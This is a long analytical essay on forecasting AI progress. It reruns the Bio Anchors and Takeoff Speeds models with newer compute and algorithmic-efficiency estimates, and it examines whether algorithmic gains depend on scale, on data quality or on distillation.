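If V3 showed progress of about 2.75x a year (0.44), close to the minimum implied by the comparison with GPT-4, the estimate would fall from 3x to 2.9x. If it showed 20x a year (1.3), as a reader might have gathered from the headlines, the estimate would double to about 6x. The table also gives an intermediate case, in which matching V3 with GPT-4's methods would have taken three times GPT-4's compute. The last column assumes the same gap of 6 OOM and fourfold yearly growth in training compute.

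| What V3 showed | On the log₁₀ scale | Updated rate | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.75x a year | 0.44 | 2.9x | About one month later |
| 5.4x a year | 0.73 | 3.7x | About five months sooner |
| 20x a year | 1.3 | 6x | About 14 months sooner |

The headline reading has such a large effect partly because it is assigned the same error as the other readings, which is too small for it. It comes from the comparison with Llama 3.1 405B, which covered only five months. Over that period, a twofold mistake in estimating how much compute a typical developer would have needed changes the yearly rate by about 0.7 on the log10 scale, or a factor of five. With an error that large, even an apparent gain of more than 300x a year would raise the estimate only to about 3.7x a year.

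The comparison with GPT-4 is evidence of catch-up progress rather than frontier progress, so an error of 0.2 may be too small even for that comparison. A forecaster who raised the error to 0.3 to allow for this would move only 20% of the way towards the new result.

The size of the revision also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who still used Cotra's faster rate of 1.41x a year, with the same uncertainty, would have had to raise it to about 1.8x after seeing 2.75x. In the same example, that change brings the forecast date forward by about a year. DeepSeek gave forecasters a good reason to change their dates if they had not yet accounted for earlier published measurements.

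## What happens when the old models are rerun with newer numbers?

Rerunning the old models with recent measurements moves their dates earlier by a decade or more. In early 2025, Crox put such measurements into the Takeoff Speeds model, and the date for full economic automation moved from 2040 to about 2030. Faster algorithms explain only part of this change, because Crox also cut the training requirement 5,000-fold, which had a larger effect than all the new growth rates combined. A year later, Alexander used Crox's work to argue that Bio Anchors had failed mainly because Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress. The argument holds up well for her growth rates, but it is harder to establish for her date, which also depends on a requirement that nobody can measure yet.

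### Faster growth

With Epoch AI's newer growth rates for training compute and algorithmic efficiency, effective compute grows about 12x a year. In the original interactive version of Davidson's model, it grew about 2.5x a year.

Users of that model can't enter a rate of algorithmic progress directly. The model calculates the rate from the growth of research inputs (researchers and the compute for their experiments) and the returns to research. Crox kept Davidson's figure of 1.25 for the returns and raised the growth of inputs from about 18% a year to 140%:

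2.4^1.25 ≈ 3.0

With the old setting, the same formula gives about 1.2x a year.

Crox picked 140% growth in research inputs because it reproduces the measured 3x. Nobody had measured inputs growing this fast, though Crox points out that spending on training compute grows about 2.5x a year and that economic theory gives reasons to expect research spending to keep pace. He could instead have left input growth at 18% and raised the returns to about 6.6. That would fit the past equally well, but research would speed up far more once AI began to contribute, so Crox's choice is the more cautious one.

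For hardware, Crox assumed faster growth in AI training's share of the world's chips. He kept the old assumption about total spending on chips, because the AI boom had not yet led to much more chip production.

These changes to growth move full automation from 2040 to late 2034. The shift is smaller than the simple growth formula would suggest, likely in part because the model caps training at 10% of the world's chips. With faster growth, training reaches this cap sooner, and physical compute then grows much more slowly.

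### A lower requirement

Crox replaced Davidson's requirement for full automation, 10³⁶ effective FLOP in 2022 algorithms, with an estimate based on existing AI. He put the best systems of late 2024, such as o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at up to about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, using their prices to estimate their unpublished sizes. He judged that they could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development. In Davidson's model, AI that can do every task needs 6 orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI that can do 1% of them. Starting from 2.5% leaves about 5.3 orders of magnitude, for a requirement of 2 × 10³² effective FLOP.

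Crox concedes that the 2.5% is hard to support with evidence. He cites METR's tests, in which the best models of late 2024 scored about as well on research engineering problems as human experts given around four hours. The humans improved much more when given longer. Epoch AI's interviews with AI researchers also suggested that early automation would come mostly through software engineering. Both findings support the view that AI could do some research work, but neither includes a percentage.

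The width of the gap affects the result more than the exact percentage of tasks the 2024 systems could do. If they could do only 1%, the requirement would be about 5 × 10³² FLOP, which adds roughly four months at 12x growth. Each extra order of magnitude in the gap adds almost a year.

Past algorithmic progress cancels out of this estimate, so only future progress affects the date. If algorithms had improved more slowly since 2022, the effective compute of the 2024 systems would be lower, but the requirement would fall by the same factor and 5.3 OOM would still remain.

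Crox ran the model with each change separately and then with both.

| Change to the model | Full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The changes overlap, so the effect of each depends on which is applied first. Faster growth moves the date by about five years on its own, but only about three once the requirement is lower. The lower requirement moves it by eight years on its own and six after the change in growth. Averaged over the two orders, growth accounts for about four of the eleven years and the requirement for about seven. Crox attributes about half of the shift to growth, a little more than these figures support. Algorithms account for slightly more than half of the correction to growth, so they explain only about two years, or a fifth of the total.

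The rerun changes the date of automation more than its duration. AI automates 20% of tasks in 2026 instead of 2036, and all tasks two to three years later. In Davidson's original model, the median time between those two points was three years, according to Open Philanthropy.

The 2030 headline comes from three scenarios that Crox worked out in spreadsheets.

| Scenario | AI research tasks that 2024 systems could do | Gap from 1% to 100% | Growth | Full automation |
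|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 OOM | Continues at current rates | End of 2026 |
| Central | 2.5% | 6 OOM | Compute slows from 4x to 2.5x a year by the early 2030s, algorithms from 3x to 2.25x | 2027–2028 |
| Conservative | 1% | 8 OOM | Compute slows from 4x to 1.5x, algorithms improve 1.5x throughout | 2035 |

Crox gives the mean as 2030. The aggressive and conservative scenarios each push all their assumptions in one direction, so this mean isn't equivalent to the median of Davidson's 10,000 simulations. The spreadsheets leave out AI's contribution to research until about the last year. Crox estimates that this contribution brings the central date forward by one to two years, and that full automation would arrive by 2030 even without it.

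### Alexander's verdict on Bio Anchors

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander compares the growth rates in Cotra's and Davidson's old models with Epoch AI's measurements. He thinks both forecasters were close on spending and hardware, but "got killed on algorithmic progress". The last column below gives each difference in orders of magnitude and as a share of the total shortfall.

| Yearly factor | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI | Share of the shortfall |
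|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.4x | 1.7x | 13% |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3x | 1.4x | 5% |
| Length of training runs | Left out | 1.5x | 27% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3x | 3.0x | 55% |
| Effective compute | 2.4x | 10.7x | 100% |

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6x better each year, but their factors multiply to about 2.4x. The 3.6x is Epoch AI's figure for the growth of physical compute, so he seems to have copied the wrong number. This error makes the old forecasts look better than they were.

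Algorithms were the largest single error, but leaving out the length of training runs accounts for another quarter of the shortfall.

To illustrate how these rates affect a forecast date, suppose that developers were 12 OOM short of the requirement in 2020, roughly the gap Alexander mentions, and that growth was steady from then on. This is not a rerun of Cotra's model.

| Rates | Growth in effective compute | Date |
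|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.4x a year | 2052 |
| Algorithms corrected | 5.5x | 2036 |
| Compute corrected | 4.6x | 2038 |
| Both corrected | 10.7x | 2032 |

Alexander writes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to today's expectations. In this example it does, giving a date about four and a half years later than the full correction. But correcting compute alone comes almost as close. Either correction removes most of the error because the original growth was so slow. Averaging over the order of the corrections, as before, attributes about 11 of the 20 years to algorithms and about 9 to compute.

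Alexander also says that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox recalculates it with Epoch AI's numbers. That date depends on both those numbers and Crox's judgement about the share of research that 2024 systems could automate. With the new numbers alone, the model gave late 2034.

The example is unfair to Cotra in one respect, because it applies the 1.4x annual growth in spending from 2020. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra expected a $1 billion training run by 2025 and used the slower growth only after that. At 1.4x a year, spending would have taken 16 years to reach $1 billion from the roughly $4.6 million that GPT-3 cost in 2020.

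Cotra's 2020 inputs implied that the largest training run of 2025 would use about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the largest actual runs that year. Her compute forecast was about right partly because she overestimated spending and underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy. But she assumed that algorithmic efficiency would grow 1.3x a year, and the newer estimate is 3x, which compounds to a 65-fold difference over five years. Nearly all of the shortfall in effective compute up to 2025 therefore came from algorithms, which supports Alexander's verdict better than his own table does.

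The example also ignores Cotra's ceilings on algorithmic progress. With the medium-horizon anchor's ceiling of 3 OOM, raising the rate to 3x a year wouldn't change the date in the example. Algorithmic progress would reach the ceiling in 6 years instead of 26, but spending and hardware would still need about 35 years to cover the other 9 OOM. This may help explain why Hadshar found that changing the halving time made so little difference to the dates from Cotra's actual model. A forecaster who corrects Bio Anchors for faster algorithmic progress has to raise the ceilings as well as the rate.

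### How much of the error was the requirement?

Daniel Kokotajlo thought critics of Bio Anchors were focusing on the wrong input. In a comment on Hadshar's follow-up post, *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, he wrote that the distribution of training requirements was the most subjective and most important input. When he changed only that distribution in Cotra's model to one he found reasonable, the median moved to about 2030.

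Kokotajlo's settings for Davidson's model put the requirement for full automation at about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. On Cotra's original compute path, with algorithms improving 1.3x a year, developers would have that much effective compute in about 2031. A lower requirement could therefore account for the whole difference between Cotra's date and current ones, without any correction to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress.

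*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* makes a similar complaint, arguing that estimating the compute needed for AGI was the hard part of the job and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. A calculation that multiplies several rough guesses can be surprisingly accurate if each guess is within a factor of two, because the errors partly cancel, but not if one guess is off by many orders of magnitude.

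Alexander's claim that the choice of anchor hardly matters over a distance of 12 OOM is true only once the growth rates are right. Crox cut Davidson's requirement by 3.7 OOM. In the example above, a cut of that size moves the date ten years earlier at Cotra's original rates, but less than four years earlier at the corrected ones. How much of the error each mistake explains therefore depends on which is counted first.

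Hobbhahn's rerun, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, changed several inputs at once, so it can't settle the question. His main conclusion was that if AI needs less compute than the human brain, most of the probability falls between 2025 and 2035 instead of the following decade. By December 2023, even his aggressive version seemed too conservative to him. He had also changed his mind about hardware, the one input on which he had been more pessimistic than Cotra. His earlier estimate relied on 32-bit arithmetic, while AI developers were using lower-precision formats and specialised circuits that had improved faster.

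Another rerun moved the median date in the opposite direction, from about 2050 to about 2090. Hadshar kept Cotra's training requirements but put into her model the median forecasts of superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, from the 2022 tournament. They expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, with compute needs halving every 1.6 years, but the date moved later because they also expected much slower growth in spending and a slower fall in hardware prices. Their forecasts implied that the largest training run in 2024 would cost $35 million, with spending then doubling about every eight years. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, had already cost about $50 million.

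The forecasters did not endorse the 2090 date, and most were far more sceptical of transformative AI than the model's output would suggest. The exercise still shows that a large enough error in the spending estimate can outweigh a better estimate for algorithms. In her follow-up, Hadshar gave her own best guesses. She cut Cotra's halving times by 35%, but also assumed a somewhat smaller training run in 2025 and slower growth in spending afterwards. With these changes, the probability that developers could afford the compute for transformative AI by 2050 rose only from 46% to 53%.

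Some of the recent speed-up may not come from any of these inputs. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* points out that GPT-5 probably took at most about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations of GPT had each taken about 100 times as much as the one before. It attributes much of the recent progress to reasoning models and describes them as the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted. Alexander agrees that they caused a visible jump, but considers it too small to matter over many orders of magnitude. One commenter put the gain at about two years of progress and argued that longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring people. The 3x rate in Alexander's table comes from pretraining, so it mostly excludes these gains. Anyone who counts them as algorithmic progress will attribute more of the error to algorithms.

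Rerunning the model can't show how much of the error came from Cotra's compute requirement, because researchers will learn the true requirement only when someone trains the kind of AI she forecast. They can already check her growth rates against what happened, but for now they can compare her date only with newer forecasts. Alexander says that Crox's date of 2030 "matches the current vibes", which is a weak standard for deciding which of Cotra's inputs was wrong.

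### Objections to the Takeoff Speeds model

One fault in Davidson's model directly affects Crox's rerun, and new inputs can't fix it. The code needs an amount of effective compute for every level of automation, but the user enters only the requirement for 100% of tasks and the gap between 20% and 100%. The code fills in the other levels by stretching or shrinking a curve of fixed shape.

Rerunning an old model with a higher compute requirement for the hardest tasks can, strangely, make it predict that investors will "wake up" sooner. Suppose a forecaster raises that requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP but still thinks AI can do 20% of tasks at 10³². The gap between the two widens from four orders of magnitude to seven, which stretches the whole curve, including the part below 20%. The compute needed for 5% of tasks then falls from about 4 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and investors "wake up" about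 two and a half years sooner.

The curve also distorts Crox's results. With his lower requirement, AI's share of research tasks in the interactive model rises from about 2.5% in 2024 to about 20% in 2025. Crox calls this jump an artifact of the curve's shape and expects a smoother rise.

Davidson doubted the lower part of the curve. He expected the gap between 1% and 20% of tasks to be at least roughly as wide as the gap between 20% and 100%, but the code makes it about half as wide. When one critic changed the code to match this view, Davidson's date moved about two years earlier, because the easier tasks then took less compute. The same change would have the opposite effect in Crox's version. He measures upward from what AI could do in 2024, so a wider gap leaves further to go. The two gaps would then be 4 OOMs each, or 8 in total, which Crox used only in his conservative scenario. Using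 8 in his central scenario would delay his date by up to two years at 12x growth, and by more if growth slows.

Trent Kannegieter's *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* gave several other reasons to expect later dates. The most specific reason concerns the "parallelization penalty", the model's allowance for researchers duplicating one another's work. At the default setting of 0.7, doubling research effort adds about 1.6 times as much to the cumulative total. Kannegieter argued that competing companies and countries would keep their work secret and that uninformed investors would fund many bad projects. He lowered the setting to 0.1, at which doubling adds only 1.07 times as much, and the date moved from 2040 to 2045.

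Kokotajlo tried the same change and got a delay of two years with the aggressive settings and three with his own. He also objected that AI may help by making each existing researcher faster, which doesn't create the duplicated work that comes from hiring more people. This seems right for a coding assistant but is less convincing for thousands of AI systems working on the same problem, although another commenter thought such systems could share what they learned almost instantly.

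Kannegieter also questioned whether more compute could give the AI of 2020 the abstract reasoning needed to do safety-critical jobs without supervision. If it couldn't, progress might stop until someone found a new method, and adjusting the model's growth rates would not represent that delay. He worried that AI-generated text and copyright lawsuits would reduce the supply of good training data. Crox expected data shortages to become a serious constraint only at around 10³⁰ physical FLOP, probably after 2030.

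The model also leaves out political shocks. Kannegieter estimated that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most cutting-edge chips, would delay progress by about 20 months while other manufacturers caught up. Metaculus forecasters at the time gave a 40% chance of a full-scale invasion by 2035. Those figures imply an expected delay of at most eight months, but an early invasion would affect Crox's central scenario far more than a forecast for the 2050s, because it would interrupt the few years in which he expects most of the growth.

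## Can algorithmic progress be separated from compute?

Compute-based forecasts multiply training compute by an efficiency factor, which assumes that a better algorithm saves the same fraction of compute in small and large training runs. That is probably false for some of the most important innovations. The Transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, seems to save a larger fraction as training runs grow. If much of the measured algorithmic progress also depends on scale, part of it came from the growth of compute, and a forecaster who adds a separate 3x a year for algorithms may count that growth twice.

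### Parallel curves and steeper ones

On a graph of capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, each algorithm has its own rising curve. Multiplying compute by an efficiency factor shifts the whole curve to the left. If a new method needs a third of the compute, its curve is parallel to the old one and about half an order of magnitude to its left, from the smallest experiment to the largest commercial model.

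A new method can also make the curve steeper, so that its efficiency gain grows with training compute. Such a method, called a scale-dependent innovation, might save a tenth of the compute in a small test and nine-tenths in a leading model.

The mathematics is short. A language model's prediction error usually falls towards a floor as a power of training compute. Suppose the error above the floor is a ÷ C^p for the new method and b ÷ C^q for the old one, where C is training compute and the other letters are constants. To match the new method, the old one needs more compute by a factor of

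efficiency gain = k × C^(p/q − 1)

where k depends on a, b and q. If p equals q, the curves are parallel and the gain is the same at every scale. If p is larger, the gain keeps growing with compute, even if nobody invents anything else.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes imagines an industry that switches to Transformers in 2018 and then never changes its algorithms again. If the Transformer's advantage over the previous design is ten times larger at 2025's scale than at 2018's, the usual method records a tenfold gain in efficiency between those years.

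### Comparing Transformers with the older design

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested whether this happens. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, using small models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* removed individual improvements from a modern Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. No single improvement saved as much as 4x, and the savings did not multiply. Based on their separate effects, four changes made since 2017 should have saved 3.5x together, but they saved only about 1.3x. At small scales, all the improvements tested explained less than 10x, and innovations assessed only from other papers explained less than another 10x, for a combined total under 100x. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implied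 a total of about 22,000x.

A possible explanation is that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. In the formula above, the fitted values are p = 0.093 and q = 0.067, so each tenfold increase in compute a little more than doubles the Transformer's advantage. Later improvements to the Transformer hardly changed the slope.

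Another gain that depended on scale came from correcting a mistake. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models rather than more training text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and training text should grow about equally, and trained a model called Chinchilla that way. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit using DeepMind's formula for prediction error, without training models themselves. In their calculation, the two rules do about equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP, but at 10²³ the Chinchilla rule is nearly ten times as efficient. Byrnes suggests that the correction took so long because the mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, and because finding it took a series of expensive experiments.

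Gundlach and colleagues place the 2025 compute frontier at about 10²³ FLOP. Extrapolated to that scale, the gains since the LSTM total 21,400x. The last column gives each change's share of the total in orders of magnitude.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 846x | 68% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | nearly 10x | 23% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | about 2.5x | 9% |

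The same method gives 6,930x from 2012 to 2023, or 2.23x a year. That is within a factor of about three of Ho and colleagues' total, and better data or many small improvements could explain the difference.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the result depends on a long extrapolation. The training runs used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and those for LSTMs used less than 10¹⁷. Reaching 10²³ FLOP means extending the curves by five or six orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI's Anson Ho calls heroic, and the slopes might change over that range.

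The sensitivity analysis in a November 2026 revision gives an idea of how much this matters. It starts from a lower total gain of 3,360x by 2023, or about 2.1x a year. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, while holding the result measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485x to 35,860x, or 1.8x to 2.6x a year over 11 years. If the curves don't have to pass through the measured result, the range widens to between 17x and 2,160,000x.

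The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or change its slope. But 10²³ FLOP reflects the trend among notable models in general, and training GPT-4 took roughly 200 times as much. If the curves keep diverging, the gain for the largest models is bigger than 21,400x.

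The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but much weaker evidence of how large it becomes. They also show that a rate of algorithmic progress is meaningful only if the researcher names the older algorithm used for comparison. If developers keep training the same modern Transformer, with mixture-of-experts, on ever more compute, its efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. In Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, its efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer stays at 2x, so the rate of progress is zero.

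In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, calculates how much of the progress would have happened without larger training runs. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain between 2017 and 2025 is 155x, or 1.9x a year instead of 3.5x. Measured in orders of magnitude, larger runs therefore account for about half of the progress, and the switch to Transformers accounts for nearly all of the rest. Even this may understate the role of scale, because Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain from mixture-of-experts as a constant 2x. Forethought cites two papers in which that gain grows with compute, one putting it at 7x at 10²² FLOP and the other at 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP.

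### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the training data in these experiments, and better data is the main rival explanation for fast progress. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that developers changed the core design of their models rather little between 2022 and 2024. In recent years they have also replaced barely filtered web pages with carefully selected and synthetic text, much of it close to the tasks on which they test their models. (Synthetic text is text that another AI has written.)

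Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having an almost identical architecture, and Millidge attributes nearly all of the improvement to data. But Qwen3 was also trained on much more text, which takes more compute, so the comparison doesn't isolate data quality. Millidge also points to spending on data. Two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, apparently mostly from large AI developers.

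Millidge admitted that the argument relied on experience more than on detailed evidence, and proposed an experiment to test it. Researchers could train old and new model designs on old and new data, always with the same compute, and see whether the new designs or the new data helped more.

In September 2026, Patel and Han published an experiment much like the one in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a publicly known model design and a public collection of text. The oldest pair was GPT-2's design and a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest pair was the design of OLMo 2, an open model, and UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered collection. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

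At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by 12.0x over the six years (1.51x a year), and newer model designs reduced it by 3.7x (1.24x a year). Better data raised the scores of old and new designs by a similar number of benchmark points, but the savings in compute did not multiply. Together, the two changes reduced the compute needed by about 15x, or 1.57x a year. A forecaster who measured them separately and multiplied the results would get 44x, about three times the actual reduction.

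This supports Millidge for small models, but the result may not hold for large ones. Patel and Han note that a small model can learn only a limited amount, so it matters a great deal which text it sees. A large model has more capacity and may do better with more text, even if the average quality is lower. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering helped when compute was scarce, but that with enough compute it was best not to filter at all. Data quality could therefore be a scale-dependent innovation whose gain shrinks, rather than grows, with compute.

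The experiment may also have missed some benefits of new designs. Many designs keep training from failing as models and chip clusters grow, which makes very large runs possible but doesn't save much compute in small ones. Patel and Han also did not test synthetic data or text that developers pay experts to write, which are central to Millidge's argument. Their combined estimate of 1.57x a year is well below the usual 3x, and they list the small scale of their experiment among the likely reasons.

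The data and scale explanations partly concern different measurements. Gundlach and colleagues, like Ho and colleagues in 2024, measured how well models predict ordinary text. Training on mathematics practice questions may do little to improve those predictions, but it can greatly improve scores on mathematics benchmarks. Better data is therefore a more natural explanation for the estimates of faster progress based on benchmark scores than for the 22,000x figure.

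Leaving aside cheaper hardware, nanochat cost about 100 times less to train than GPT-2, probably for several reasons. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that 8x might have come from better data, 5x from better learning algorithms and 2.5x from tuning the software to the hardware. These figures are guesses that fit the total. But a large contribution from data is plausible, because nanochat learned from selected educational pages and the benchmark tests reasoning and knowledge.

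Epoch AI's Ho also thinks that both data and scale matter. Scale alone can't easily explain why models improved so much in the year before he wrote, when training compute grew little. But he isn't convinced that data explains everything, because some studies that tried to exclude synthetic data and distilled models still found very fast progress.

### Cheap models that learn from expensive ones

Distilling a large model into a small one can inflate estimates of algorithmic progress. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP to train a large model, then uses its outputs to train a small one with 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If the small model is nearly as good, researchers will measure a 33-fold improvement in efficiency, because they normally count only the compute used in each model's own training run. But a developer starting from nothing would need both runs, which together use 3% more compute than training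 the large model alone.

Synthetic data raises the same problem whenever a larger model generates it. Some of the apparent algorithmic progress then comes from the compute used to train and run the larger model.

Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to match an existing capability but, unlike most methods that save compute, doesn't let a developer build a better model with the original budget. If nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP has no better model to learn from. Distillation therefore speeds up catch-up progress much more than frontier progress.

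Progress in small models also depends on continued investment in large ones. Byrnes argues that small models keep improving largely because the models they learn from do. If the leading developers stopped improving their best models, followers could use distillation to close the remaining gap, but they would gain little from it after that.

Leading developers may use distillation too. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5, a very large model. If so, counting only o3's own training would underestimate how much compute it took to reach o3's capabilities.

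### Double counting in a forecast

Applying a 3x annual gain from algorithms to a training requirement can count some progress twice, depending on which algorithms the requirement assumes. Cotra stated her requirements in terms of 2020 algorithms, and by then the leading language models were already Transformers. Her estimate of what a 2020 model could do with far more compute should already include the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs, which grows with compute. But Ho and colleagues estimated the 3x rate from models going back to 2012, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of it reflects that same advantage.

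A rough correction is to remove the switch to Transformers from Gundlach and colleagues' total by dividing 21,400x by 846x, which leaves about 25x. If all of that gain came between 2020 and 2025, efficiency improved about 1.9x a year. At that rate, closing the 6 OOM gap in the earlier example, with training compute growing fourfold a year, takes about 6.8 years instead of 5.6.

On this accounting, Cotra's faster rate of 1.41x was still too low, but by less than the usual comparison with 3x suggests. But the correction leaves out better data and post-training. Multiplying the corrected rate by Patel and Han's 1.51x a year for data would give almost 3x, though their own experiment suggests that the two gains don't fully multiply. The case for a rate near 3x after 2020 therefore depends more on data and post-training than on new model designs.

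Byrnes describes another way to count progress twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their maximum speed. It buys many more, and delays in moving data between them cut their speed to 40% of the maximum. Its engineers then rewrite the software and get back to 60%. The company could reasonably describe their work as a 1.5x improvement in algorithms, but a forecaster who has already counted all the new chips at 60% would then count the same gain twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that Amodei's estimate of 4x a year includes some improvements of this kind. Such improvements are also limited, since no chip can run at more than 100% of its maximum speed.

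### What happens if compute slows down

If algorithmic gains depend on scale, slower growth in compute delays AGI in two ways. Training runs grow more slowly, and developers get less additional benefit from scale-dependent methods. A model that assumes a fixed 3x gain from algorithms includes only the first effect.

The table shows how much the second effect could matter. It keeps the gap of 6 OOM and assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year while compute grows 4x. In the last two columns, half of that algorithmic progress, measured in orders of magnitude, depends on the growth of compute. Forethought's calculation suggests that the share was roughly half in the past.

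| Yearly growth of compute | Years to close the gap, algorithms fixed at 3x | Algorithmic progress if half depends on scale | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 5.6 | 3.0x | 5.6 |
| 2x | 7.7 | 2.3x | 9.1 |
| 1.5x | 9.2 | 2.0x | 12.4 |
| None | 12.6 | 1.7x | 25.1 |

If compute keeps growing at its recent pace, the forecast date is the same whether or not algorithmic progress depends on compute growth, so past data on the largest models can't easily show which assumption is right. The dates differ by about three years if compute growth falls to 1.5x, and by more than twelve if it stops. Crox's central scenario for the Takeoff Speeds model slowed compute growth and algorithmic progress together, which is safer than slowing compute growth alone.

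The past share may not hold in the future. Forethought argues that larger training runs may make entirely new methods worthwhile, and that nobody can infer how good these will be from methods that worked at smaller scales. The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models may be an example. It needs a model that can already solve some problems, so it would probably have achieved little with a model as small as GPT-2. Larger runs could also make good methods easier to find, because the improvement would be obvious.

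The same uncertainty affects proposals to limit the size of training runs. One proposal would cap them at 10²⁴ FLOP and also restrict research on algorithms, partly on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If much of that fall depends on ever larger runs, the cap would remain effective for longer and the research restrictions would be less necessary. Distillation from existing models could still weaken the cap.

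### Davidson's reply

Scale dependence matters most for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster while the supply of computing hardware stays roughly fixed. These forecasts depend on how much algorithms improve with additional research. Researchers often estimate this by dividing the past growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If part of the past efficiency gain came from larger training runs, this estimate is too high for a period in which training runs can't grow.

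Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this argument but expects the correction to be small. In an example with invented numbers, he supposes that mixture-of-experts saves only 1.1x compute when researchers discover it, but 4x after training runs have grown a thousandfold. Someone who credits the discovery with the full 4x would greatly overestimate what research could achieve with fixed compute.

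Davidson thinks AI companies avoid most of this error because they probably measure progress every few months, against their own recent algorithms. In his example, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. It estimates that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, which implies a 3.3x efficiency gain. To remove the effect of scale, the company should train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5x.

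The correction is modest because each new measurement restarts the comparison. The Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs drops out of the calculation because both models being compared are Transformers. Only methods discovered since the last measurement can inflate the result, and compute has grown little in that time. Davidson's invented numbers seem reasonable given Gundlach and colleagues' slopes, which imply that tripling compute would increase even the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs by only about 1.5x.

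This is a good defence of estimates that companies make in this way, but Davidson is guessing about how they make them. It doesn't apply to the 3x that most public forecasts use, because Ho and colleagues estimated that figure from more than a decade of models, over which compute grew enormously. The corrected figure isn't right for every forecast, either. In the example, 2.5x is right if compute stays fixed, and 3.3x is right if it keeps tripling each year. A model that covers both a period of growing compute and a period of fixed compute needs an equation that connects the two rates.

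Some evidence suggests that algorithmic progress can speed up without faster growth in compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, while growth in its training compute had not sped up. METR's best guess was that AI's help with research was the main reason. This counts against the view that extra research achieves almost nothing without faster growth in compute. But Anthropic's training compute was still growing, so, as Davidson says, the episode doesn't show what would happen if that growth stopped.

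Data that OpenAI published in late 2026 leave the same question open. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026; Ajeya Cotra also wrote Bio Anchors) reports how well 13 of the company's models predicted text from its own codebase. Since February 2026, the prediction error has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs, better algorithms and training data with more code could each have contributed. To separate them, researchers would need to know how much compute each model took and how well the older algorithms would have done with the same amount. This is close to the comparison Davidson wants companies to publish.

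## How do newer forecasting models treat algorithms?

Newer forecasting models calculate algorithmic progress instead of assuming a fixed yearly rate. The best known, the AI Futures Model, derives it from the supply of researchers, the help they get from AI and the compute they have for experiments. It also estimates the training requirement from what AI can already do, whereas Cotra relied on comparisons with brains. A wrong estimate of past algorithmic progress therefore distorts the forecast less than it did in Bio Anchors. But the forecasts now depend heavily on how much AI speeds up research before it can replace researchers, and evidence from November 2026 suggests that the model had badly underestimated that speedup.

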